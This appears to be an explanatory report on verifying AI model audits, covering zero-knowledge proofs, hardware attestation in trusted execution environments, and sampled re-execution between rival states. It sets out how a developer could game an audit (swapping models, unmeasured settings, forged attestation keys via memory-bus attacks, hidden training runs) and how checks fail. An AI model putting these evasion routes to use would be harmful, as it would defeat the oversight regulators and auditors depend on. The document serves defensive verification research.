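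The conversion lowered the accuracy of ZKAUDIT's image classifiers by at most 0.7 percentage points. Language models are more sensitive, because one different word can change everything that follows. Solberg found that Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text. If that rate held for an answer and each position were independent, the two versions would agree on 20 tokens in a row about 5 percent of the time. FlashProve's integer model differed from the 16-bit one at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another.

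Different wording doesn't necessarily make an answer more or less harmful. On two other models, Sable's integer versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals in tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. But neither test measures harmful answers, so if the proved count for the integer version is 14, the real model's count could be 12 or 17.

A dishonest developer could also try several conversions and keep the most cautious one. Sable makes this harder by using a fixed program for the conversion, but somebody still has to check that the committed weights came from that program. The cleanest solution is to give customers the integer version. They would get a slightly worse model, since its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts words, was 8.3 percent higher on the same text.

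In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the copy. The developer runs the ordinary model, commits to a record of the computation, and then proves randomly chosen pieces of it, allowing for rounding. But the guarantee has large gaps. Song acknowledges that at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass.

Far fewer changes could mislead the audit. If the developer forced the first ten words of a harmful answer to be a refusal, the model would probably go on refusing. Lowering the tolerance from 50 to 10 percent takes 6.6 times as many samples, and the work of proving grows roughly in proportion. Even then, ten changed words in a 200-word answer are only 5 percent, which is within the tolerance. Song explicitly leaves such small changes out of the system's goals. The system may suit customers who fear that a provider has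 switched to a cheaper model, but it isn't strong enough for counting harmful answers.

### Could anyone prove how a frontier model was trained?

A test of 100 prompts needs only proofs of inference. Other audit claims concern training, such as whether a developer left out certain data or stayed below a limit on computing power. Proving every training step, as ZKAUDIT does, is infeasible for the largest models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would add an overhead of about 500,000 times the computation used for training.

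Their own proposal, from June 2026, is to commit to everything and prove only samples. They estimate that this would add about 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. Nobody has built the full system, so the figures for it are estimates. It would work like this:

1. **Before training**, the developer publishes a hash that covers the architecture, the dataset and the starting weights. The architecture itself stays secret.
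2. **During training**, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the developer publishes the hashes. A separate device on the network hashes the data that pass between machines.
3. **When the auditor challenges a step**, the developer reruns it from stored weights. A zkVM checks randomly chosen numbers from the rerun against the published hashes and recalculates them, with the same floating-point rounding as the chip.

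This design needs no integer copy because the zkVM reproduces the rounding, but it needs training to be exactly repeatable, which accounts for most of the estimated overhead. Forcing the chips to sum numbers in a fixed order added 1.6 to 8.2 percent overhead on a model with 7 billion weights. One common way of splitting a large model across chips would add much more overhead until someone writes a new communication routine for it.

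Sampling is very good at catching widespread deviations but can miss rare ones. If 1 percent of the numbers in a table are wrong, checking 4,605 of them will miss the problem about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If only one number in 10,000 is wrong, the same check will miss it 63 percent of the time. Sampling the steps of a run can also miss violations. If the developer uses forbidden data in 1,000 of a million steps and the auditor challenges 100 steps at random, the developer has a 90 percent chance of escaping detection. More challenges would help, but by the paper's estimates, proving a single step would occupy 1,024 chips for about seven hours.

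The network device is necessary because the developer produces all the other evidence and could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never happened. In the stronger version of the proposal, the device is a passive tap that the auditor owns and installs, so readers must trust whoever built it and protected it from tampering. That trust would be a delicate matter between rival states. In the weaker version, the developer's own network cards sign the hashes, so readers must trust the card maker and its firmware. Neither version covers traffic between chips inside one machine, or training on machines that nobody has tapped.

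Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems. The riskiest concerns backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to change each weight. They say nobody has yet proved backpropagation in zero knowledge for a complete language model in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Their first target is a transformer with a million weights. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol.

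The proposal also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many leading models depend on both, so the paper's estimate of about 36 months to a deployable prototype looks optimistic. The 2 to 10 percent is better read as a target for simpler models than as the likely overhead for today's largest ones.

### A sound proof of a wrong number

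A proof about a program is only as reliable as the program itself. In April 2026, Trail of Bits demonstrated this by forging Google's zero-knowledge proof about quantum attacks on elliptic curves. Google's program, which ran inside the SP1 zkVM, read the secret quantum circuit, tested it on 9,024 random inputs and counted its operations. Google's own proof showed that the circuit needed no more than 2.1 million Toffoli gates.

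Trail of Bits produced a proof that reported zero Toffoli gates for a circuit that used about 6 million. The proof passed Google's unpatched verifier and had the same verification key as the original. Memory-safety and logic errors in Google's program made it miscount on a specially prepared input. The proof system worked as designed, because it correctly established that this program had reported zero for some hidden input. Google has since patched the program, and Trail of Bits says that Google's scientific claims are unaffected.

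In an AI audit, the developer is in the same position as Trail of Bits, because the developer supplies the hidden weights and answers. If the program that counts harmful answers mishandles some unusual input, the developer can search for that input in private and exploit it. Zero knowledge makes the fraud harder to discover because nobody else can inspect the input.

Publishing the program is therefore important, even when the prompts must stay secret. Trail of Bits could find the errors only because Google had released its simulator with thorough instructions. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also published its system's code, so outsiders can look for similar mistakes.

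Speeding up proving can make a system less secure. Google's program skipped some memory checks, and Trail of Bits presumes that this was to reduce the computation needed for proving, since the zkVM has to prove every check. Developers have even more reason to save steps in programs that handle large language models. FlashProve's designers used the proof checker Lean to confirm that its protocol is sound, but according to Solberg, they tested the software that implements it rather than proving it correct. A mistake in that software could still let a false result through.

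### From a proof of 5 to a claim about the model

Even if the proof system and the program have no errors, the developer whose model gave 14 harmful answers has several ways to get a valid proof that it gave only 5.

| What the proof leaves open | How 14 could become 5 | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Whether customers get the committed model | The developer commits to a more cautious variant and tests that | Proofs for a random sample of customers' answers |
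| Whether the prompts were fair | The developer sees the prompts first and trains the model on them | A random draw of prompts after the developer has committed to the weights |
| Whether fixed-point arithmetic matches the real model | The integer copy happens to refuse more often | A comparison of both versions on the same prompts |
| Whether the verification key belongs to the agreed program | The developer proves a program with a laxer scoring rule | A key that the auditor computes from the published code |

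Proofs of inference can help with the first problem. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* focused particularly on proving which version of a model is running, because a modified version may no longer deserve its evaluation results. Proving every answer would take too long. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary system needs just to read the same text. A regulator could instead pick 100 past answers at random and demand proofs. A developer who had used another model for 5 percent of answers would escape detection only 0.6 percent of the time. The regulator has to choose after the developer has sent the answers, because a developer who knew which answers would be checked could use the committed model for those.

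Song points out that an honest provider who runs the ordinary model sometimes can't produce a proof, because the integer copy would have chosen a different word. A missing proof is therefore weak evidence of cheating, and a developer who did switch models can blame the rounding. The regulator could set a maximum failure rate based on tests of both versions. A proof also covers only what the commitment covers, so the commitment has to include hidden instructions and filters around the model. FlashProve-Next includes hidden instructions in its commitment.

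An auditor can select test prompts using public randomness, which ZKAUDIT also uses. After the auditor commits to a pool of 10,000 prompts and the developer commits to the weights, a public random number selects the 100 for the test. This prevents the auditor from picking prompts to suit a particular result and the developer from knowing in advance which ones to train on. The pool may still be unrepresentative, so somebody independent should examine it.

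A second public random number can fix the model's random word choices, so the developer can't keep rerunning the test until it gives a good result. Sable's proofs can cover these choices, but FlashProve doesn't check them. An auditor who uses FlashProve therefore has to test the model with a setting that always picks the most likely word, even if customers get more varied answers.

The verification key is a short string that reveals nothing about the program it was computed from. An auditor who accepts the key from the developer may be checking proofs of the wrong program. To avoid this, the auditor has to compile the agreed source code and compute the key independently. The developer must specify the exact compiler and settings, since a different compiler can produce a different program, and so a different key, from the same source code. A matching key confirms which program was used, but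 that program may still be incorrect, as the Google case showed.

When people decide which answers are harmful, as in the Gemini audit, the proof can show only that the committed model generated the 100 answers, not that five of them were harmful and the other 95 safe.

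## Whom does a hardware attestation ask us to trust?

Most proof systems for large models need an integer copy of the model, a lot of extra computation, or both. A trusted execution environment (TEE) needs neither, because the ordinary model runs inside the protected part of the chip. But the attestation is a record signed by the chip and doesn't prove that the computation was right, so readers have to trust the company that made the device, whoever can open the machine, and the people who decided what the attestation covers.

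### From a key in the chip to a signed report

Intel sells two kinds of TEE for servers. SGX protects a single program, and the newer TDX protects a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. AMD's SEV-SNP also protects virtual machines. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a post from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains the parts that their attestations share. For a test with 100 confidential prompts, the process would go like this:

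1. **Identity.** During manufacture, the chip maker fuses a secret key into the chip. No software is supposed to be able to read it.
2. **Measured boot.** As the machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software and mixes the hash into a register. If the register holds m and the next piece is s, the new value is H(m, s), where H is a hash function. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice. The final value, called the measurement, depends on every piece and on their order.
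3. **Challenge.** The auditor sends a random number that nobody has used before. Without it, the developer could replay an old report from a day when the machine ran the agreed software.
4. **Report.** The chip signs the measurement, the version of its firmware and the random number. The software inside can add data of its own, such as the hash of the weights.
5. **Certificate chain.** The auditor checks the signature against the chip's public key, and then checks the certificates that vouch for that key. The chain ends at the chip maker's root key. Without it, the auditor would know only that some key had signed the report.
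6. **Comparison.** The auditor compares the measurement with the value that the agreed software should produce.

Large models also need graphics chips (GPUs), which the processor's measurement doesn't cover. NVIDIA's H100 has its own key, measured firmware and a separate certificate chain that ends at NVIDIA. Software in the processor's TEE fetches the GPU's report and can attach it to the processor's report, and the two chips encrypt the data that passes between them. Readers then have to trust both chip makers to be honest and competent.

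Only the person who chose the random number can tell that it was fresh, so it doesn't help a customer who reads the report a year later. The auditor could instead use a random beacon, such as the hash of a recent Bitcoin block, and then enter the report in a dated public register. Any reader could then see that the chip signed the report between the block's date and the date of the register entry.

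### A secret that somebody has to keep

Like the holder of a setup secret, whoever controls a root key can forge evidence. They could certify a key for a chip that doesn't exist and use it to sign a report of 5 harmful answers. Gloria Z notes that this works for any measurement.

Participants in a setup ceremony destroy their shares of the secret, but a chip maker has to keep its root key for years because it needs that key, or keys certified by it, for every new chip. A ceremony also needs only one honest participant, while relying on a root key means trusting one named company, even if the company divides the key among several employees.

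The company also has to obey its government. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, raises the possibility that the United States could demand chip keys through a national security letter, an order the recipient may not disclose. The government issued more than 11,000 such letters in 2023. The post calls this use speculative because it depends on Intel and AMD still holding the key material for the processors they have sold.

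The big advantage of hardware keys is that a leaked chip key endangers only the reports signed with it, whereas a leaked setup secret endangers every proof made with the same parameters. The chip's maker can also revoke its certificate if somebody notices the leak. A leaked root key would be far worse, because revoking it would invalidate the certificates of every chip below it.

AMD also gives a chip a new key when its firmware changes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how the key is derived. In simplified form, the key for firmware version v comes from hashing the chip's secret seed 255 − v times, so version 3 takes 252 hashes and version 4 takes 251. An attacker who breaks version 3 would have to reverse the hash to get the key for version 4, which is infeasible. An auditor who accepts only version 4 is therefore safe from that attacker.

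Shen and Qin defeated this protection by extracting the seed itself from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They needed control of the machine's software but no special equipment. With the seed, an attacker can forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released. An auditor's safest policy is to refuse reports from Milan processors.

AMD's chips sign with elliptic-curve keys, so a large quantum computer could also compute the private keys from the public certificates. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel is adding quantum-resistant cryptography as it moves its customers to TDX. Existing attestation reports will keep their old signatures, so they need reliable dates as much as zero-knowledge proofs do.

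### Counting harmful answers inside a TEE

Schnabl and colleagues built an audit procedure around such reports. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the prompts and the scoring code. A TEE then starts from a published software image, creates a new pair of encryption keys, and publishes an attestation containing the public key. The developer checks this attestation before encrypting the weights with the public key, and the auditor checks it before sending the prompts and scoring code.

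Inside the TEE, the test runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops faulty or malicious code from interfering with the rest of the system. Only one combined result comes out. A final attestation links this result to the hash of the weights and the hash of the code and prompts.

If the committed model gives 14 harmful answers, the TEE reports 14, and the hashes would expose a swapped model or a laxer scoring rule. A developer who reruns the test on the same setup in the hope of a better result should get the same answers, because the prototype fixes the starting value of the random number generator. A developer who runs the machine could still block the result from reaching the auditor, so the auditor should count a missing result as a failure.

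The prototype ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's type of TEE, with the weights compressed to 4 bits each. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of the benchmarks XSum (summaries of news articles), MMLU (multiple-choice questions), and ToxicChat (conversations that may provoke toxic answers).

| | Nitro Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU with 16-bit weights |
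|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from doing without a GPU. A processor outside the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, which is the overhead given in the paper's summary. The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as that unprotected processor, largely because it required renting a bigger machine. A small audit is still affordable. If the 100 answers averaged 200 tokens each, the test would take about three hours and cost $1.16.

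Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with protected GPUs to have an overhead of around five times. The overhead may be much lower, since a TEE added only about 1 percent to the running time in tests by Rajore and colleagues.

Compressing the weights raises the same question as making an integer copy. In an optional first step of the procedure, a TEE compresses the full model and signs the hashes of both versions. This stops the developer from passing off a different model as the compressed one, but it can't guarantee that the compressed model behaves like the full one. The two behaved nearly alike in the ToxicChat test, where the compressed model gave 12 toxic answers and the 16-bit model gave 13.

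Anyone who relies on a Nitro attestation has to trust Amazon for everything, since Amazon supplies the hardware, runs the machines and signs the reports. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge this dependence but argue that memory encryption keeps out attackers with physical access. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Nitro has no memory encryption and doesn't protect against an Amazon insider who can reach the machine. The argument fits Intel's and AMD's products better, though researchers have since defeated the encryption in those products.

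### When more than two parties have secrets

Real audits can involve more parties. A benchmark consortium may own the prompts, an auditor the scoring code and a developer the weights, while a regulator sets the pass mark. *Cove* (2026) notes that earlier projects designed a new protocol for each such arrangement and had to re-establish the chain of trust. It instead offers reusable attested computations that an audit can join into a workflow with many stages and parties. The examples include a confidential benchmark and a procedure for two sides to verify the capabilities of each other's models.

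In the audit with 14 harmful answers, one stage could run the model on the prompts and pass the encrypted answers to a second stage for scoring. A third could compare the count with the regulator's limit and publish only "fail". If every stage signed the hashes of its inputs and outputs, a reader could trace the verdict back to the committed weights without seeing the weights, the prompts or the count. The auditor could later improve the scoring code without changing the other two stages.

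Parties who share a TEE also have to worry about each other's code. Malicious scoring code might leak some of the developer's weights. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) criticises an existing platform, Cocos AI, because its attested list of programs and datasets doesn't specify which of them may exchange data. The 2cVM design makes the rules for exchanging data verifiable too. Limiting the output also helps. A count between 0 and 100 carries less than seven bits of information, so one published score could leak only a minute part of a model.

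Dividing an audit into stages doesn't reduce how much we have to trust the chips. If every stage runs on the same make of chip, one flaw can affect them all. Cove's open-source version runs on Intel TDX through dstack, a toolkit from the cloud company Phala, and researchers had already broken that combination in 2025.

### Three attacks in two months

In September and October 2025, academic researchers disclosed three attacks on TEEs, each using a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that Battering RAM and WireTap work only with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works with DDR5, which the newest TEEs use.

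| Attack | Target | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | About $50 | A virtual machine with a backdoor passed attestation |
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The researchers took a signing key and forged reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | The researchers took signing keys from fully trusted machines and ran GPU work unprotected |

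Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, recounts that in the Battering RAM experiment, AMD's security processor attested to the integrity of a virtual machine that had been tampered with. The encryption worked as its designers intended, but they had assumed that the wires between the processor and the memory would carry signals unaltered.

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, matters most for AI audits. The researchers bought their equipment second-hand, although earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. They took attestation keys from Intel machines with the status "UpToDate", which is supposed to mean that a machine is fully trusted, and could then sign any report they liked. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, so their GPU work passed NVIDIA's checks while running without any protection. All applications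 that rely on dstack lost their guarantees.

A developer with a stolen key could forge a report without running the test. The report could contain the measurement of the agreed software, the hash of the committed weights and a count of 5. Its signature and every certificate up to Intel's root key would be valid.

### When the developer owns the machine

The chip makers don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. In its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix, for the same reason. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't repair the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so those processors will probably stay vulnerable for as long as people use them.

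This position is reasonable for the customers the makers have in mind. A bank that rents computers from a large cloud company worries mainly about hackers and curious administrators. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes cloud data centres' better resistance to physical attacks, compared with other places, to their guards, cameras and access controls. An outsider would have to get past the guards, and an employee might need accomplices, any of whom could report the plan.

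The same reasoning fails if the audited developer owns the machine, because the guards then work for the company that would be the one cheating. Its technicians routinely open servers to replace faulty parts, so an unusual repair wouldn't attract attention. Chuang and colleagues found the same mismatch in blockchain projects, which use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator, even though the chip makers assume that the operator protects the hardware.

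Google was both developer and operator in the Gemini audit. Forging the result physically would probably have required several employees to take part or keep quiet, and the damage from exposure could have been enormous. That is a good reason to think Google didn't cheat, but it is based on the company's reputation. The attestation protects much better against a single dishonest administrator than against a company decision to cheat.

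Dionna Glaze worked on this technology at Google. In remarks quoted in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, she calls the goal of removing the machine's host from the trusted parties "a bad one" because no layer of security has ever been perfect. In her view, the technology is useful because it makes forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive. That is a sensible aim for a cloud service, but an audit needs more because it checks a company that may have a strong interest in the result.

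### Attacks disclosed in 2026

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed in September that the problem persisted after it was first publicized. The attack uses a device that costs $159 in parts and that somebody with access to a server can install in minutes. The rest of the attack happens in software. It worked against Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and the server version of Intel SGX. On TDX, the researchers could start a virtual machine with a backdoor and give it the measurement of a legitimate one, so that it passed attestation.

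TDX has an optional stronger mode called cryptographic integrity. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers demonstrated two of their attacks, reading another customer's memory and switching a protected machine into debug mode, only in the default mode. But the stronger mode doesn't stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine. A developer who wants to turn 14 into 5 would forge that measurement, so an auditor can't rely on the stronger mode to protect the score.

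Some attacks need only software. *Mior* (2026) describes one that lets a malicious operator read and change the memory of virtual machines protected by AMD SEV-SNP, or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another that leaks data from such machines. The makers can't dismiss these as physical attacks, because SEV-SNP mainly offers protection from the operator's software.

Makers can often repair software flaws with new firmware, so reports include the firmware version. Gloria Z argues that auditors should treat older versions as insecure as soon as a fix appears. Certificates already issued are harder to deal with. Mior appeared on 4 September 2026, but someone who had found the flaw earlier could have forged a report signed in August. If the files still exist, the auditor can ask for another run on repaired hardware.

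The auditor's prompts can also leak to the host machine. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used only software on the host to recover the prompts that users sent to language models inside Intel TDX. Before a model reads a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or part of a word in a table, and the host can observe which parts of the table it uses without decrypting anything. The lookup happens on the main processor, so a protected GPU doesn't prevent the leak.

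The attack doesn't change the score, but a developer could use it to learn all 100 prompts and train the next model on them. Intel excludes this type of leak from its guarantees too. Hornetz and colleagues built a tokenizer whose lookups form the same pattern for every prompt, and found the slowdown acceptable. An auditor can include such a tokenizer in the agreed software, or write new prompts for every test.

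### Proving where the machine is

An ordinary attestation doesn't reveal where a machine is. This is a problem if an auditor tries to avoid physical attacks by running the test in an independent company's guarded data centre. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that anyone can download the firmware that Google publishes for its cloud and run it on a TDX machine in a basement. The attestation looks the same as one from Google's data centre because Google adds no signature of its own. A developer with a stolen key could therefore claim that the test had run in a secure building.

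The proposed remedies add a statement about who holds the machine. Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds already sign their attestations. Intel has designed a scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs for each processor it holds. When the post appeared, the tools for the scheme weren't ready and AMD had announced no equivalent. A project called Proof of Cloud sends people to confirm that a particular company holds a particular machine. *TEE Anchor* also proposes endorsement by organisations, across different types of TEE.

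Chuang and colleagues mention the stricter option of accepting only processors on a list. The auditor could inspect one server, record the identity of its processor and reject reports from any other. A key stolen from a different machine would then be useless.

These endorsements identify who holds the machine, but they don't show that the holder is honest. If the audited developer holds it, readers still have to trust the developer. Moving the machine to the auditor's office protects the score from the developer, but the auditor might then attack the memory to get the weights. A third party such as a cloud company could hold the machine instead, but several of the largest cloud companies also develop AI models or invest in companies that do. Alternatively, the developer and the auditor could keep the machine in a cage that neither can open alone.

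Secrets can also reach the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed how an attacker can divert a connection so that a user checks the attestation of a genuine server but encrypts data for a compromised one. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. An auditor who trusted such a connection could send the 100 prompts to the developer. The flaw affected products including Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

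### Settings outside the measurement

Even if the chip is sound and its holder is honest, a report covers only what the chip measured. Gloria Z thinks gaps in the measurement may be the most likely way for these systems to fail, because an attacker can exploit them without breaking any cryptography. The usual gaps are settings that a program reads when it starts, such as feature switches and environment variables. Trail of Bits heavily emphasized this problem in its audit of the WhatsApp system.

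Suppose the test software reads the location of the model's hidden instructions from such a setting. The measurement covers the software but not the setting. For the audit, the developer points the setting to a file that tells the model to refuse anything doubtful, and the count drops to 5. Customers get the model with the normal instructions. The attestation for the audit is still genuine, and the weights still match the commitment.

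When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these tables can contain code that the operating system runs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that Google's cloud supplies the tables without signed reference values, so auditors can't tell whether they are harmless. In principle, Google could use the tables to take control of a protected machine whose firmware measurement looks correct.

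The measurement also describes only how the machine started. Someone who exploits a flaw in the operating system could replace files during the test without changing the launch measurement. The best defence is to leave whatever the test doesn't need out of the machine's software image. Gloria Z recommends an image with no remote login, no command shell and no tools for installing software. The company Tinfoil includes its configuration file in the measurement, and the first program to run enforces the file's rules and adds the GPU's attestation to the report.

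Designers can make similar mistakes when they hash the model. If the software hashes the weights and then converts them to another format, the hash does not verify the conversion. If it hashes each number separately and ignores the order, a developer could rearrange the weights into a very different model with the same hash. A reader can find such errors only if the code is public and somebody can show that it produces the measured software.

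### Other work on the same hardware

An attestation covers only one TEE, not the rest of the machine. The host software can start a second virtual machine with a different model and no monitoring, and neither the first virtual machine nor its attestation would show this. In the example, the developer could run the audited model in one virtual machine and serve customers from another. Customers who demand an attestation with every answer, as the design by Schnabl and colleagues allows, would notice the switch, but others probably wouldn't.

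This omission is much more serious when the claim covers everything a developer does, such as a promise not to train new models above a certain size. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. Every GPU appears to be busy with permitted work, but 1 percent of the computing power, equivalent to 100 GPUs or 10¹⁷ operations per second, goes to a secret training run. The run would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

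Training rarely uses the full speed of the chips. At 40 percent of full speed, the secret run would take about 290 days. But an inspector can't count on the developer being inefficient. To rule out such a run within a year at full speed, the inspector would have to account for all but about 32 (0.3 percent) of the 10,000 GPUs. Inspectors would struggle to measure a busy data centre that accurately.

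Requiring an attestation from every GPU isn't enough to reveal work that nobody reports. Gloria Z suggests checking the reports against physical signals, because training and ordinary use have different patterns of power consumption and network traffic. An inspector could also pick a GPU at random and demand a quick calculation with the weights that should be in its memory. A GPU secretly holding another model would have to load the right weights first and would answer too late. Inspectors could read the chips' internal activity counters as well, but attackers have used such counters to extract secrets from TEEs, so more thorough monitoring could expose the data the TEEs are meant to protect.

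## Can rivals who trust no common chip maker verify each other's AI work?

Every attestation depends on a chip maker's root key, and two rival states may have no chip maker that both of them trust. They could still check much of each other's work by re-running parts of it. One side commits to a record of what its machines did, and a facility that both sides accept re-runs a random sample of the recorded work. Such systems exist mostly as designs, and they depend on guards and inspectors as much as on cryptography.

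### When the audited party is a state

Suppose the developer is a state laboratory and the auditor works for a rival state. A treaty bars both states from using any model that gives more than 5 harmful answers to 100 agreed prompts. The laboratory's model gives 14.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, MIRI working paper, 2026) assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies cheat together. They own the buildings, can open any machine and may be able to make suppliers alter chips before delivery. The inspecting state is also a threat, because inspections give it a good opportunity to steal model weights.

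Sabotage by a chip supplier can be nearly impossible to detect. Cankaya cites researchers who changed a chip's behaviour by altering only the trace impurities in its silicon. This added no parts and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would probably miss the difference.

The inspectors do have one advantage, because a cheating treaty member wants to stay undetected. It loses as soon as one attempt comes to light, while an openly hostile attacker can fail many times and try again. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from exposure, exceeds the gain. If the laboratory would lose ten times as much from exposure as it gains by cheating, any chance of detection above 10 percent should deter it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, similarly argues that treaty hardware needs to make tampering evident,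 as nuclear inspectors' equipment does, but not impossible.

### Re-running a random sample

Re-execution between rivals would work like this:

1. **Record.** The laboratory stores the inputs and outputs of its machines, with the settings needed to repeat each computation. The inspectors receive only hashes.
2. **Challenge.** Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random.
3. **Re-run.** The laboratory brings the data behind those hashes to the agreed facility, which repeats the computations.
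4. **Compare.** The data must match the hashes, and the new outputs must match the recorded ones.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order". A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes re-runs, but if the available methods can't give enough assurance about some chips, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors or approved devices keep confirming that they are off.

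The facility can repeat a test of 100 prompts in full, but it must sample the laboratory's other work. That work needs checking too because the laboratory could test a cautious model, honestly report its score of 5, and then let its government use the model that scored 14. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 graphics chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day, far too many to repeat.

If a share p of the records is false, one random check fails to find a false record with probability 1 − p. The chance that n checks catch at least one is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1 percent false records and 300 checks, it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The total number of records doesn't matter, so 300 checks work as well for 17 billion records as for 100,000.

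| Random checks | 1% of records false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

In Cankaya's example, even 0.01 percent of a large fleet's work is 1.7 million requests a day, and 300 checks would probably miss them. If the cheating continued and the inspectors made 300 new checks every day, they would have a 95 percent chance of detecting it within 100 days.

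### What the 95 percent assumes

The formula assumes that the records describe what the machines did. A laboratory that writes its own records could answer its government's requests with the forbidden model, then run the permitted model on the same requests and record only the permitted model's answers. Every check would pass, so someone other than the laboratory has to capture the evidence while the machines are working.

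The records also have to be complete, because sampling them can't reveal work that nobody recorded, however large the sample. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat this as two problems: undeclared work in known data centres, and undeclared data centres. For the second, they suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction.

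Another assumption is that a check always recognises a false record. If it does so only half the time, the chance of detection in the 300-check example falls from 95 to 78 percent. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fabricate records that pass a partial re-run, even though it never did the work, so the facility would need further tests to catch them.

Honest records can also fail a check because of a hardware fault or a missing setting. If one honest record in 1,000 fails, 300 checks have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons and wants both sides to agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch. Without such a procedure, an accidental mismatch could destroy the treaty, or a cheater could pass off a real violation as an accident.

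Repeating a computation exactly would prevent many false alarms. According to Cankaya, this requires the same type of chip, weights, software versions, division of work between chips, and number of requests processed together. Only the number of requests changes constantly, and the laboratory can log it as a single number.

### Recording traffic with untrusted devices

Cankaya separates capturing evidence from evaluating it. Simple devices called network taps hash all the traffic on a data centre's cables without interpreting it. The complicated analysis happens later, on a small sample, in a closed facility. This leaves attackers little to exploit in the taps, and inspectors can re-examine old records with better software.

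Neither side will trust a tap that the other side made. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* by letting each side watch the other's equipment. The inspectors supply the processor that computes the hashes. Its output passes through a fibre splitter, a piece of fused glass that sends the same light down two cables. The laboratory gets one copy, computes the hashes itself and confirms that the processor sent nothing else.

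The processor could still hide a message in the timing or colour of the light. To prevent this, the laboratory receives the hashes on its own equipment and sends them out again on a fixed schedule. A second splitter lets the inspectors confirm that the laboratory hasn't changed the hashes. Both sides must trust the splitters, but these contain no electronics or software, and an inspector can examine them under a microscope.

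The laboratory could also hide messages in its ordinary network traffic, using packet fields that are normally random, such as a connection's starting sequence number. The device overwrites these fields with numbers that neither side can choose. Each side commits to a number before either number is revealed, and the device then combines the two. If the laboratory chose 38 and the inspectors chose 85, the device could add them and keep the last two digits, 23. The result is random if either side chose at random. Like a setup ceremony, this needs only one honest participant, but nobody has to destroy a secret afterwards.

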